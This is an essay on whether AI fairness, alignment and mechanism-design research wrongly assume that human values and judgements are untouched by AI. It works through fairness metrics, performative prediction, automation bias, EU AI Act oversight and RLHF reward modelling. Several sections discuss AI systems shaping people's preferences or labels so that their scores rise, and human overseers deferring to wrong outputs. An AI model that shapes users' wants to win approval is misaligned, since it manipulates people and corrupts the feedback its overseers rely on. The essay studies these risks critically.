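# Do AI ethics and safety programmes presuppose human values independent of AI influence?

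## The independence assumption and the programmes said to make it

The independence assumption is that the human knowledge or values used to judge an AI system are not themselves products of AI influence. Researchers who want to know whether a system is fair, safe or useful usually check it against what people know, prefer and value. This check is unreliable if AI has shifted people's knowledge or values towards those of the system being judged. Critics say that three research programmes rely on the assumption: FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI), alignment and mechanism design.

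### What each programme takes from people

FATE researchers study the harm that deployed systems do, especially to groups that institutions have long treated badly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) divides the work by the letters of the acronym. Fairness research deals with bias in data and models, accountability research looks for the legal or institutional party who must answer for a harm, and transparency research tries to make automated decisions intelligible to the people they affect. Fairness research mostly uses human standards that institutions had before computers arrived. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, describe the task as translating the criteria that human institutions already rely on into an algorithmic setting. One criterion requires that similar people receive similar treatment,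 and another compares acceptance or error rates between groups. Calculating an error rate requires a record of the right answers, which usually comes from people. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that techniques for removing bias typically rely on existing datasets both to make the correction and to judge whether it worked.

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on human intentions, preferences or values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe the usual test of success as whether the system reliably produces outcomes that people judge desirable or acceptable. In practice, alignment relies mostly on preferences. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment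 and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They trace this substitution to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that an observer can infer what an agent values from what it does.

Mechanism design is the design of rules that turn people's reported preferences into a collective decision with chosen properties. It is a branch of game theory, and AI research has borrowed a good deal from it. Most game theorists take the rules of a game as given and ask how people will play. The mechanism designer, as Dean and colleagues explain, starts from the outcome and works back to the incentives that would produce it. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. No bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them, so the item goes to whoever values it most. The human input is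 each bidder's private valuation, which the auction gives them no reason to misreport. But the proof assumes that bidders already know what they want, and does not address how they came to want it. Economists call such preferences exogenous, meaning fixed outside the system under study, as opposed to endogenous preferences, which the system helps to form.

### Independence is not stability

"Independent of AI" can mean at least three things, and an argument that works against one of them may miss the others.

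Causal independence means that what people believe and value does not depend on what the AI system does. Write θₜ for a person's cognitive state at time t, that is, everything about them that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. Causal independence holds if θₜ has the same probability distribution whatever policy π the system follows:

P(θₜ | π) = P(θₜ | π′), for every time t and every pair of policies π and π′.

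One of the policies can be "switched off" to give the no-AI baseline, which is how people's beliefs and values would have developed without the system. Kanwal and Tran reject this equation in their own model, where a person's next state depends on both the system's action and the interface that frames it.

Evidential independence means that human judgements supply evidence that did not come from the AI system being judged. A system can influence a judgement without removing this independence. Suppose a system points out a shadow on an X-ray that a doctor had missed, and she looks again and agrees. The system changed her belief, but her agreement is still evidence because it rests partly on what she saw herself. If she had signed off without looking, her approval would only repeat the system's opinion. *Technohybridism* (2026) extends the worry from single judgements to whole societies. If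 users and institutions keep adopting the phrasings, distinctions and lines of inference that machines supply, the background against which people assess claims may stop being fully independent of the machines. This claim is conditional, and its force depends on how much people adopt.

Normative independence means that what a system ought to aim at is not settled by attitudes the system can change. The aim of a program that calculates the load on a bridge doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas a program built to maximise next year's approval ratings can influence the opinions that define its target. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad distinguish the normative problem of which values AI systems should act on from the technical problem of making them do so, and they observe that technical proposals often presuppose an answer to the normative problem. If the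 answer is whatever people turn out to prefer, normative independence is lost. Using the preferences people had before they met the system would preserve it, but would hold them to opinions they may have had good reason to drop.

Stability means only that values do not change over time, so it is different from causal independence. A test for stability compares values at two dates in the same history, while a test for causal independence compares them at the same date in two possible histories.

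Human values can be unstable and still be completely independent of AI. Kanwal and Tran collect many examples of values changing without AI influence. Generations differ in their core values, partly according to how secure life was when they were young. Adolescents care more than their elders about novelty and the approval of their peers. People plan to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. After a hard choice, they tend to like what they chose more than they did before.

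AI influence can also keep values from changing. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs and entrench them by repeating them back. The eventual result would be lock-in, where a belief or value becomes dominant and hard to revise. A survey taken every ten years would then find steady values because of AI's influence.

### Stated, built in, or needed

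Programmes can also presuppose this independence in different ways. Researchers can state it as an assumption. It can be built into a formalism, so that the mathematics cannot represent human values that AI influences. Or a measure of success can depend on it, so that the results don't mean what people take them to mean if the assumption is false.

The critics considered here argue that the programmes assume independence implicitly rather than state it. Kanwal and Tran object that preferences are "implicitly assumed to be stable, well-defined, and external to the system". They find this assumption in the formalism of standard reinforcement learning, which typically encodes what people want as a fixed reward function outside the state that the system's actions can alter.

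Smart and colleagues make a similar complaint, that current methods for fine-tuning language models treat preferences as homogeneous and static. But "static" concerns the stability of preferences rather than their independence from AI. A model in which preferences changed over time, but never because of the AI system, would answer the objection about static preferences and still assume independence. Of the three adjectives in Kanwal and Tran's sentence, only "external" bears on independence.

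People can make a simplifying assumption without believing it, and the assumption does no harm while the effect it leaves out is small. An engineer may ignore air resistance, for example, while knowing that it exists. Someone who treats a user's preferences as fixed over an afternoon's use of a chatbot can make the same defence, but it gets weaker as the period gets longer and the system more persuasive.

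The allegation about measures is harder to dismiss. Kanwal and Tran argue that a test based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. This holds whatever the researchers believe about human nature. The size of the influence also matters, but the score does not measure it.

### From 55 to 64

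Suppose 100 people are asked a question with two answers, A and B. Fifty-five favour A, so a model recommends A. Nine of the other 45 read the recommendation and switch to A. Agreement with the model has now risen from 55% to 64%, although the model has not changed.

If the nine switched because of the recommendation, causal independence has failed for nine people in a hundred. But the rise alone does not establish that the recommendation caused all nine switches. Four of them might have changed their minds anyway, in which case the recommendation changed only five. Only a no-AI baseline, such as a similar hundred people who never saw the recommendation, could show how many switched because of it. Unchanged agreement does not establish causal independence either. If nine supporters of A would have moved to B over the year but the recommendation kept them with A, agreement stays at 55%, nine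 percentage points higher than it would have been without the recommendation.

To illustrate evidential independence, suppose that one answer is correct, that the odds start even, and that each person judging alone gets such questions right six times in ten. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. The original 55 to 45 leaves ten net votes for A, and 1.5¹⁰ gives odds of about 58 to 1 that A is correct. Someone who treats the later 64 to 36 as a hundred separate judgements counts 28 net votes and arrives at about 85,000 to 1. If the nine who switched to A simply deferred to the model, their new votes add no evidence, because the model passed the majority's view on to them and the analyst counted it again. If the model gave a reason and the nine checked it, their new votes deserve some weight, but the tally is 64 to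 36 in either case and can't show which happened.

Now suppose that A and B are two plans for a park, that there is no correct answer, and that the model's job is to recommend whichever plan most people favour. If it had recommended B, and one in five of A's 55 supporters had switched, B would have won by 56 to 44. Either recommendation would therefore have been right once people had responded to it. Anyone who thinks that recommending B would still have been a mistake must appeal to a standard the model could not alter, such as A's original 55 supporters or the merits of the parks. An aim with such a standard has normative independence, and A's rise to 64 has no bearing on whether the model's aim had it.

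*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a real experiment that comes close to this arithmetic, a pre-registered study of labelling with 410 annotators. In its main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination and marked the themes they found. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if three chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, a 2023 model.

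The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against the human ones with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged .47 against the unaided group and .79 against people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1, a second model, went from .44 to .79 when it was scored against people who had seen its own suggestions.

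The unaided group provides the baseline that was missing for the hundred people, so the causal reading is secure. The evidential reading is less secure. Annotators who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators, so they had not stopped reading. Unaided annotators also showed only low to moderate agreement with one another, so the suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed.

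Still, the theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, enough to give a health department a different picture of why people got vaccinated. Using these labels to judge another model might not help either. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, it reached .62, well above its score against labels from unaided people, so labels that people adopted from GPT-4 would probably raise Llama's score too.

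### The charge and the obvious reply

The strongest form of the charge holds even if nobody believes that human values are fixed. Each programme checks its systems against people's judgements. If the systems pull those people towards their own outputs, a score can rise because of influence as well as quality, and gathering more judgements from the same people makes the inflated score more precise without correcting it. The same objection would apply to developers who treat human feedback as an independent source. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the influence is hidden in how developers build AI systems, and that social dynamics can then amplify it.

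The obvious reply is that researchers already know that values change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, lists damage to human values from contact with autonomous agents among the reasons the field exists. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) calls for alignment to become a dynamic and social process instead of a fixed target. Kanwal and Tran credit Carroll and colleagues with a mathematical formalism that includes preferences in the system's state, so the system's actions can affect them. FATE researchers can say that they have always asked whose values a system serves.

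This shows that the field is not naive, but it is less clear what else it shows. A researcher can know that values change and still assume that something other than AI changes them. The review does name AI as a cause, but it presents biased or outdated values as a risk "should misalignment occur", whereas Kanwal and Tran think that well-behaved systems shape people as well. Even a researcher who accepts all of this can still publish a score based on labels from people who could see the system's answers as they labelled.

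The critics, however, cannot infer the size of the problem from its logic alone. The jump from .47 to .79 came from showing annotators the model's answers on their screens, and the effect should be smaller for people who seldom use the system they are judging. An error rate in pretrial detention, a preference comparison between two chatbot replies and a bid in an auction also draw on different human inputs, and AI may have influenced one of these inputs a great deal and another hardly at all.

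## Fairness, accountability and transparency: where human judgement sets the standard

FATE researchers rely on people for different inputs at different stages. Some fairness measures need someone to say which applicants are alike, others need a record of who deserved a loan, and at least one needs no judgement about individuals. Accountability rules put a person in charge of a system's decisions, and transparency researchers try to give that person the information to judge them. Ethics guidelines reflect what committees, and sometimes the public, think is right. AI systems can influence all of these inputs, though in different ways.

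### Deciding who is similar

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assume a similarity metric d(x, y), which gives the distance between any two people x and y for the task in hand. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome instead of a flat yes or no, and it is fair if

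D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y,

where D is the distance between the two people's probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and a bank approves the first with probability 0.7, it must approve the second with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Within those limits the bank can choose whichever classifier suits it best.

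The standard of fairness then depends on where the metric d comes from. Dwork and colleagues say it should ideally express ground truth or, failing that, the best approximation that society has agreed on. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision, because they distrust the company that does the classifying. They therefore aim for independence from that company, but not from software in general. One of their examples of a metric already in use is the credit score, which is the output of a statistical model. They also suggest that machine learning could build part of the metric, with human insight needed mainly for comparing people from different groups.

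If nobody knows the right metric, Dwork and colleagues propose asking a panel of experts how far apart selected pairs of people are. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) likewise describes a human arbiter as an alternative to a metric imposed from outside. Suppose a classifier approves two applicants with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. If the panel puts the applicants 0.1 apart, the classifier is unfair, because its probabilities differ by 0.3. If the panel has worked with the classifier's scores for a year and has come to see the applicants as 0.3 apart, the same classifier counts as fair. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method works the same way whether or not the metric is correct. This makes the method usable in many settings, but it leaves the question of whether the panel's judgement is independent of AI entirely to whoever chooses the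 panel.

### What a label stands for

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why such judgements are hard to check. They distinguish three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities people would like to base a decision on, such as an applicant's intelligence or perseverance. The observed space contains what an institution can record instead, such as an IQ score or a survey about perseverance. The decision space contains the results. They call a procedure fair if people who are close together in the construct space end up close together in the decision space.

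Nobody can inspect the construct space, so a guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", distances between people in the observed space match the true distances up to a small error. A college that accepts this worldview trusts test scores and grades to compare its applicants. Under "we're all equal", every group has nearly the same spread of ability in the construct space, so differences between groups in the records come from how institutions made the records. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for Black test-takers.

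Which method works depends on the worldview one assumes. Friedler and colleagues prove that treating people with similar records similarly guarantees fairness if "what you see is what you get" is true. Giving all groups similar decisions guarantees non-discrimination if "we're all equal" is true.

Friedler and colleagues' framework runs in one direction, from quality to record to decision. But if teachers see an admissions program's predictions before they write their pupils' references, the program's output affects the records it will later use, and those records can mislead for a reason unrelated to any group's history. Friedler and colleagues could add this route without changing the rest of the framework, so leaving it out is a simplification, not a claim that it doesn't exist.

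Measures that compare groups differ in whether they use such records at all. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a measure called equalised odds. Write Y for the label (1 if an applicant is qualified, 0 if not), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for approval) and A for the applicant's group. A model satisfies equalised odds if

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

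Qualified applicants then have the same chance of approval in both groups, and unqualified applicants also have the same chance in both groups. A weaker measure, equal opportunity, requires this only for qualified applicants. Both measures need trustworthy labels, because the label Y determines whose approval rates the auditor compares.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, leaves Y out and requires the same overall approval rate in each group:

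P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a fairness loss that can depend on both a decision d and an outcome y, but for statistical parity the loss is just d.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect these measures to the two worldviews. They object to a model if its decisions differ between groups by more than the groups differ in the quality that matters. If "we're all equal" is true, there is no difference to justify unequal decisions, which supports statistical parity. If "what you see is what you get" is true, the labels are accurate and equalised odds makes sense. Their main example is a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The available label is whether the police recorded another crime, and Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that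 police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. AI can also influence this label if software helps decide where the police patrol.

Some researchers state their assumption about labels. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, assume for their mathematics that labels reflect reality, but warn that measures based on ground truth can perpetuate bias where the ground truth is skewed. Yeom and Tschantz define intermediate worldviews, with a parameter for how biased the data are against a group. An auditor could use a similar parameter for AI influence, but estimating it would require some labels from people the system had not influenced.

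Statistical parity avoids this difficulty, but Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, they calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity but only 69.8% under statistical parity. Calculating that loss of profit requires records of who defaulted, which are labels that statistical parity itself does not use.

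Statistical parity also requires some human judgement, because somebody has to decide which groups to compare and why their approval rates should match. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may differ in ability but a fair institution should act as if they did not. Whether to act that way is a moral decision that data about applicants cannot settle. An AI system that changed people's minds about it would change what they think the approval rates should be without changing the rates themselves.

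### From 20 points to 14

Suppose two groups each have 200 applicants, 100 of them qualified. A model approves 80 of the qualified applicants in the first group, 60 in the second, and none of the unqualified applicants in either. The approval rates among qualified applicants are 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

Reviewers now re-read the files of the qualified applicants whom the model rejected. They can see the model's low scores, and they relabel half of these applicants as unqualified, 10 in the first group and 20 in the second. The measured rates become 80/90 and 60/80, or about 89% and 75%. The gap has fallen to about 14 points, although neither the model nor the set of people it approved has changed.

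| Share of rejected qualified applicants relabelled | First group | Second group | Gap among "qualified" applicants | Gap among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80/100 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Half | 80/90 = 89% | 60/80 = 75% | 14 points | 10 points |
| All | 80/80 = 100% | 60/60 = 100% | 0 points | 10 points |

The last column shows the gap that statistical parity measures, 40% against 30%, which relabelling does not change. Relabelling does change the result for equal opportunity, because the group that the model treated worse has more rejected applicants to relabel, so its measured rate rises more. If reviewers deferred to the model completely, they would report perfect equality even though the 60 qualified people it rejected would still have no loan.

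The reviewers might also be right, if the original labels were too generous and the scores helped them notice real problems in the files. In that case, 14 points is the better estimate. To find out, a second panel could read the same files without seeing the scores. If this panel relabelled only a quarter of the rejected applicants, the rates would be 80/95 and 60/90 and the gap about 17.5 points. About 2.5 points of the fall would then come from correcting real mistakes, and the rest from seeing the scores.

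*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a similar rule for checking labels that an AI system has assigned to job advertisements. The person who checks whether a job is remote must not see what it pays, because she might be inclined to label well-paid jobs as remote. Her errors would then create a link between pay and remote work in the data used to test for one. Hiding the pay protects against this one influence, but it wouldn't help if she had already learned from AI what counts as a remote job.

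The fairness statistics can't replace a blind panel. Hardt and colleagues call their measure "oblivious" because it uses only the joint distribution of labels, predictions and groups. They construct two situations with identical statistics but different causes behind the data, and prove that no oblivious test can tell them apart. They also advise users to examine how the labels came about, and don't treat passing the test as proof of fairness.

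*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves, however, that training under an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier from biased data if the bias takes one of several forms. The constraint helps by forcing the classifier to correct a measured gap, so it would change nothing in the bottom row of the table, where no such gap is left.

How far real reviewers would move towards a model's suggestions has to be tested. The annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study moved a long way, but they were not judging applicants or comparing groups.

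### When a prediction changes the outcome

A lender can do without the reviewers by waiting to see who repays. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, a person counted as in default after failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on at least one account within the following 18 to 24 months. This label records an event, so changing people's opinions would not change it.

But the lender learns the outcome only for the people it lends to. Statisticians call outcomes recorded in this way selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness. Its proposed method uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes and allows for error based on that model's confidence. In partly simulated tests, the method did about as well as an agent with access to every true label. Outside a simulation,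 there is no such agent for comparison, and the lending model's fairness depends partly on the second model's predictions about the people who were refused loans.

A system's prediction can also influence the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

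To describe this, they let the data depend on the model. Write φ for the model's parameters, Z for a person's features and outcome, D(φ) for the distribution of Z once the model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how bad each prediction is. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(φ) = E[ℓ(Z; φ)], with Z drawn from D(φ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best available model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Finding the optimal model also requires considering how the data would differ if the bank used a different model.

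One of their examples, with numbers added, shows why the two can differ. There are two equally common kinds of customer. Without feedback, the first repays with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. The model predicts 0.5 + φ for the first and 0.5 − φ for the second, and each prediction shifts the true probability by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default).

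The stable model has φ = 0.25. It predicts 0.75 for the first kind, and the true probability is also 0.75, because the prediction has raised it by 0.05. Its average loss is 0.1875. The optimal model has φ = 1/3. It predicts about 0.83 for the first kind when the true probability is about 0.77, but its average loss is lower, at about 0.183. It exaggerates the difference between the customers, which makes them behave more differently, and outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are further from 0.5. If the outcome were whether a user likes a recommended video, the same arithmetic could produce an influence incentive, meaning that the training objective would reward changes to people's cognitive states.

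Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions on the loss and on how sharply the data respond to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that in general a stable model can be far from optimal, and develop ways to minimise the performative risk directly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions are stable if they are calibrated, in a suitably demanding sense, to the outcomes they help to cause. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. But a bank's predictions could be calibrated in this way even if its interest rates had driven some customers into default.

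This work recognises that AI affects the world. Perdomo and colleagues mention that recommendations shape preferences and therefore what people consume. But they hold the loss function fixed. Their theory treats a changed preference as a change in the data and measures how well the model predicts it. Whether the change was good for the person matters only if whoever chose the loss function included it, and the theory does not describe how AI might affect that choice.

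The basic version of the theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, whether a company deploys it now or ten years from now, so it cannot represent people who slowly grow more trusting of a system that stays the same. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory also includes no case in which there is no model. Researchers can use it to compare two models, but not to define the effect of deploying a model rather than none, because that requires a no-AI baseline.

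### What an overseer has to know

Accountability usually requires a person who can overrule the system. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong, and its overseer sees only the decisions. If she approves them all, all 10 errors go through. If she rejects 10 at random, she will on average stop one error and block nine good decisions. To do better, she needs a way to tell wrong decisions from right ones without relying on the system. She might examine a scan herself, phone an applicant, or remember a similar case that ended badly.

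Knowledge doesn't help a person check an automated system if she doesn't use it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on such a system's output. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Experience evidently helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

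This influence can be difficult to see from outside. In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, annotators without suggestions spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, while those with suggestions spent between 66 and 79, although some of the extra time may have gone on an additional question about the quality of the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community whose conversations they were labelling. Those who were told that the suggestions came from AI rated them about as helpful as those who were not told. So a supervisor who looked for haste or uncertainty, or who relied on a label saying "AI", would probably have missed the influence.

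Transparency researchers usually propose that AI systems explain their recommendations, because an overseer who sees the reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this by having people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

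Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same with language models. In their pre-registered experiment, 308 participants answered factual questions, and the model's explanations increased their reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Participants relied less on wrong answers, however, when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

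This last result helps to distinguish a model's explanation of its answer from evidence that a reader can check for herself, both of which people call transparency. A system that gives a wrong answer can also produce a convincing explanation for it. With a source, however, the reader can check a page that the model did not write, and she can notice a contradiction without the model's help. Transparency therefore helps an overseer most when it shows her where to look, as the system did for the doctor who had missed a shadow on an X-ray.

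Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that manual oversight may be ineffective for systems that operate in very many places at once, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. They also note that people who label data for AI systems sometimes hand the work to other AI systems, or are influenced by the ones they use. An automated overseer can review far more decisions than a person can, but if it was trained on labels that AI produced or influenced, it may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

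Anti-discrimination law also needs a standard of comparison. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, point out that it compares a practice with a neutral baseline, meaning what a process without discrimination would look like. A court can examine a diploma requirement or a credit threshold this way and strike it down, but a generative model has billions of parameters and no single rule that a court could isolate. Abiri and Towfigh argue that such models also make the majority's way of knowing the default against which people measure every other. Their evidence on discrimination mostly concerns biased outputs, such as negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English. It supports the claim that the models have a skewed default, but it doesn't show that judges or the public have adopted this default as their own idea of neutrality.

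### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

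The rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The second confirmation adds little if both people look at the same match on the same screen and have nothing else to go on, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

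Article 14 does not yet apply. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

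The article's weakness is that an overseer who understands automation bias may still have only the system's answer to judge by. Article 14 also does not specify what proportion of errors an overseer must catch. A company could measure this by planting cases with known wrong outputs, much as Dratsch and colleagues did, and counting how many the overseers caught. Someone would have to establish the right answers without the system's help, but a few hundred cases might be enough. Checking every decision independently would defeat the purpose of having the system.

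### Principles and surveys

The ethics part of FATE looks for standards that apply to more than one decision. Many of these standards come in lists of principles. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 such documents from companies, governments and other bodies. No principle appeared in all of them, though transparency appeared in 73.

These lists predate today's chatbots, so no chatbot influenced the people who wrote them. This causal independence is limited, because people must interpret a principle each time they apply it. Two colleges can both promise fairness and admit different students if one believes "what you see is what you get" and the other believes "we're all equal". If AI systems moved people from one belief to the other, the word "fairness" would stay on the lists, but its practical meaning would change.

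Some researchers survey the public directly. The best-known survey is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill someone and asked whom it should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia.

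As evidence of opinion, these answers may be better than those from a new survey in one respect, because people gave them before they could ask a chatbot for advice. But the respondents were volunteers, and they had to choose between two outcomes written by the website's designers. Even a perfect sample would not settle what a car should do. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by age or other personal features in an unavoidable accident. A manufacturer that followed the commission would reject one of the survey's clearest results, and a later change in public opinion would not by itself make that choice wrong.

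The commission's rule therefore has more normative independence than a rule to do whatever the latest survey favours. It is also less responsive to the public, who never voted for it. Repeating the survey every few years would fix this, but the new results would reflect any influence AI had had on opinion in the meantime. Experiments on persuasion by language models suggest that this influence could be considerable.

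### The reply from within FATE

Many FATE researchers would say that none of this should surprise them, since their field grew out of the complaint that existing judgements are biased. An arrest record reflects what the police did as well as what the suspect did, and a hiring record reflects the preferences of past managers. On this view, critics who accuse FATE of trusting human judgement have confused the field with the institutions it criticises.

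*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) best supports the reply. It describes five traps for researchers who treat fairness as a property of an algorithm alone. In the "framing trap", researchers study a program's inputs and outputs but leave out the people who act on them, such as a judge who decides whether to follow a risk score. In the "ripple effect trap", they overlook how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it. Two of the five authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had co-written the paper on construct and observed spaces three years earlier.

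The ripple effect trap is almost the same as the charge critics now bring against FATE. The programme as a whole therefore cannot be said to presuppose values independent of AI. Its more technical authors also treat human judgement as open to question. Dwork and colleagues want their metric to be open to revision, and Hardt and colleagues warn that labels may be unreliable or biased.

The reply is less convincing about measurement. An auditor may know that labels reflect the prejudice of past managers without knowing how much they also reflect a screening program that the managers have used since. The two influences need different corrections. To correct for historical prejudice, the auditor can ask people outside the institution, especially those it has treated badly, and their answers may be a good check on its records. But if those people use the same AI systems as the managers, their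 answers may share an error with the records.

An organisation can prepare for this by asking its staff, before it introduces a system, to judge a sample of cases without assistance, and keeping both the judgements and the files. Years later, an auditor could give the same files to staff who had grown used to the system and see whether they judged the cases differently. Other things would have changed as well, so the comparison would need a similar office that had never adopted the system. Such offices become harder to find as adoption spreads.

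## Alignment: training on human preferences treated as fixed

Auditors use human judgements to score an existing system. Alignment researchers also use them to train the system, so distorted judgements affect its behaviour as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines people's judgements into one reward function and trains a language model to score well on it. The function has no input for how the model may have affected the people who made those judgements.

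### How comparisons become a reward

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection (pre-training) and to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, then had the model write several answers to the same prompt and paid contractors to rank them. Each ranking yields a set of comparisons in which the contractor preferred one answer to another.

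The comparisons serve to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)]).

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

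In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is a copy from before this step, and KL measures how far the two have diverged. The penalty, with weight β, discourages π from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model straight from the comparisons, but its derivation uses the same formula.

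The reward function r(x, y) treats preferences as fixed because its score depends only on the prompt x and the answer y, not on who is judging or when. Suppose that in January annotators prefer answer B to answer A three times out of four, and that in June, after five months of using the model, they prefer A three times out of four. A reward model trained only on January's comparisons would score B about 1.1 higher than A (the natural logarithm of 3), and one trained only on June's would score A higher by the same amount. A model trained equally on both months would give the two answers the same score, which doesn't match the annotators' preferences in either month.

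This is a failure of stability, and using only the June data would fix it. But those data would not show why the annotators had changed their minds. A would lead by 1.1 whether they had learned something about the subject or had got used to the model's phrasing.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

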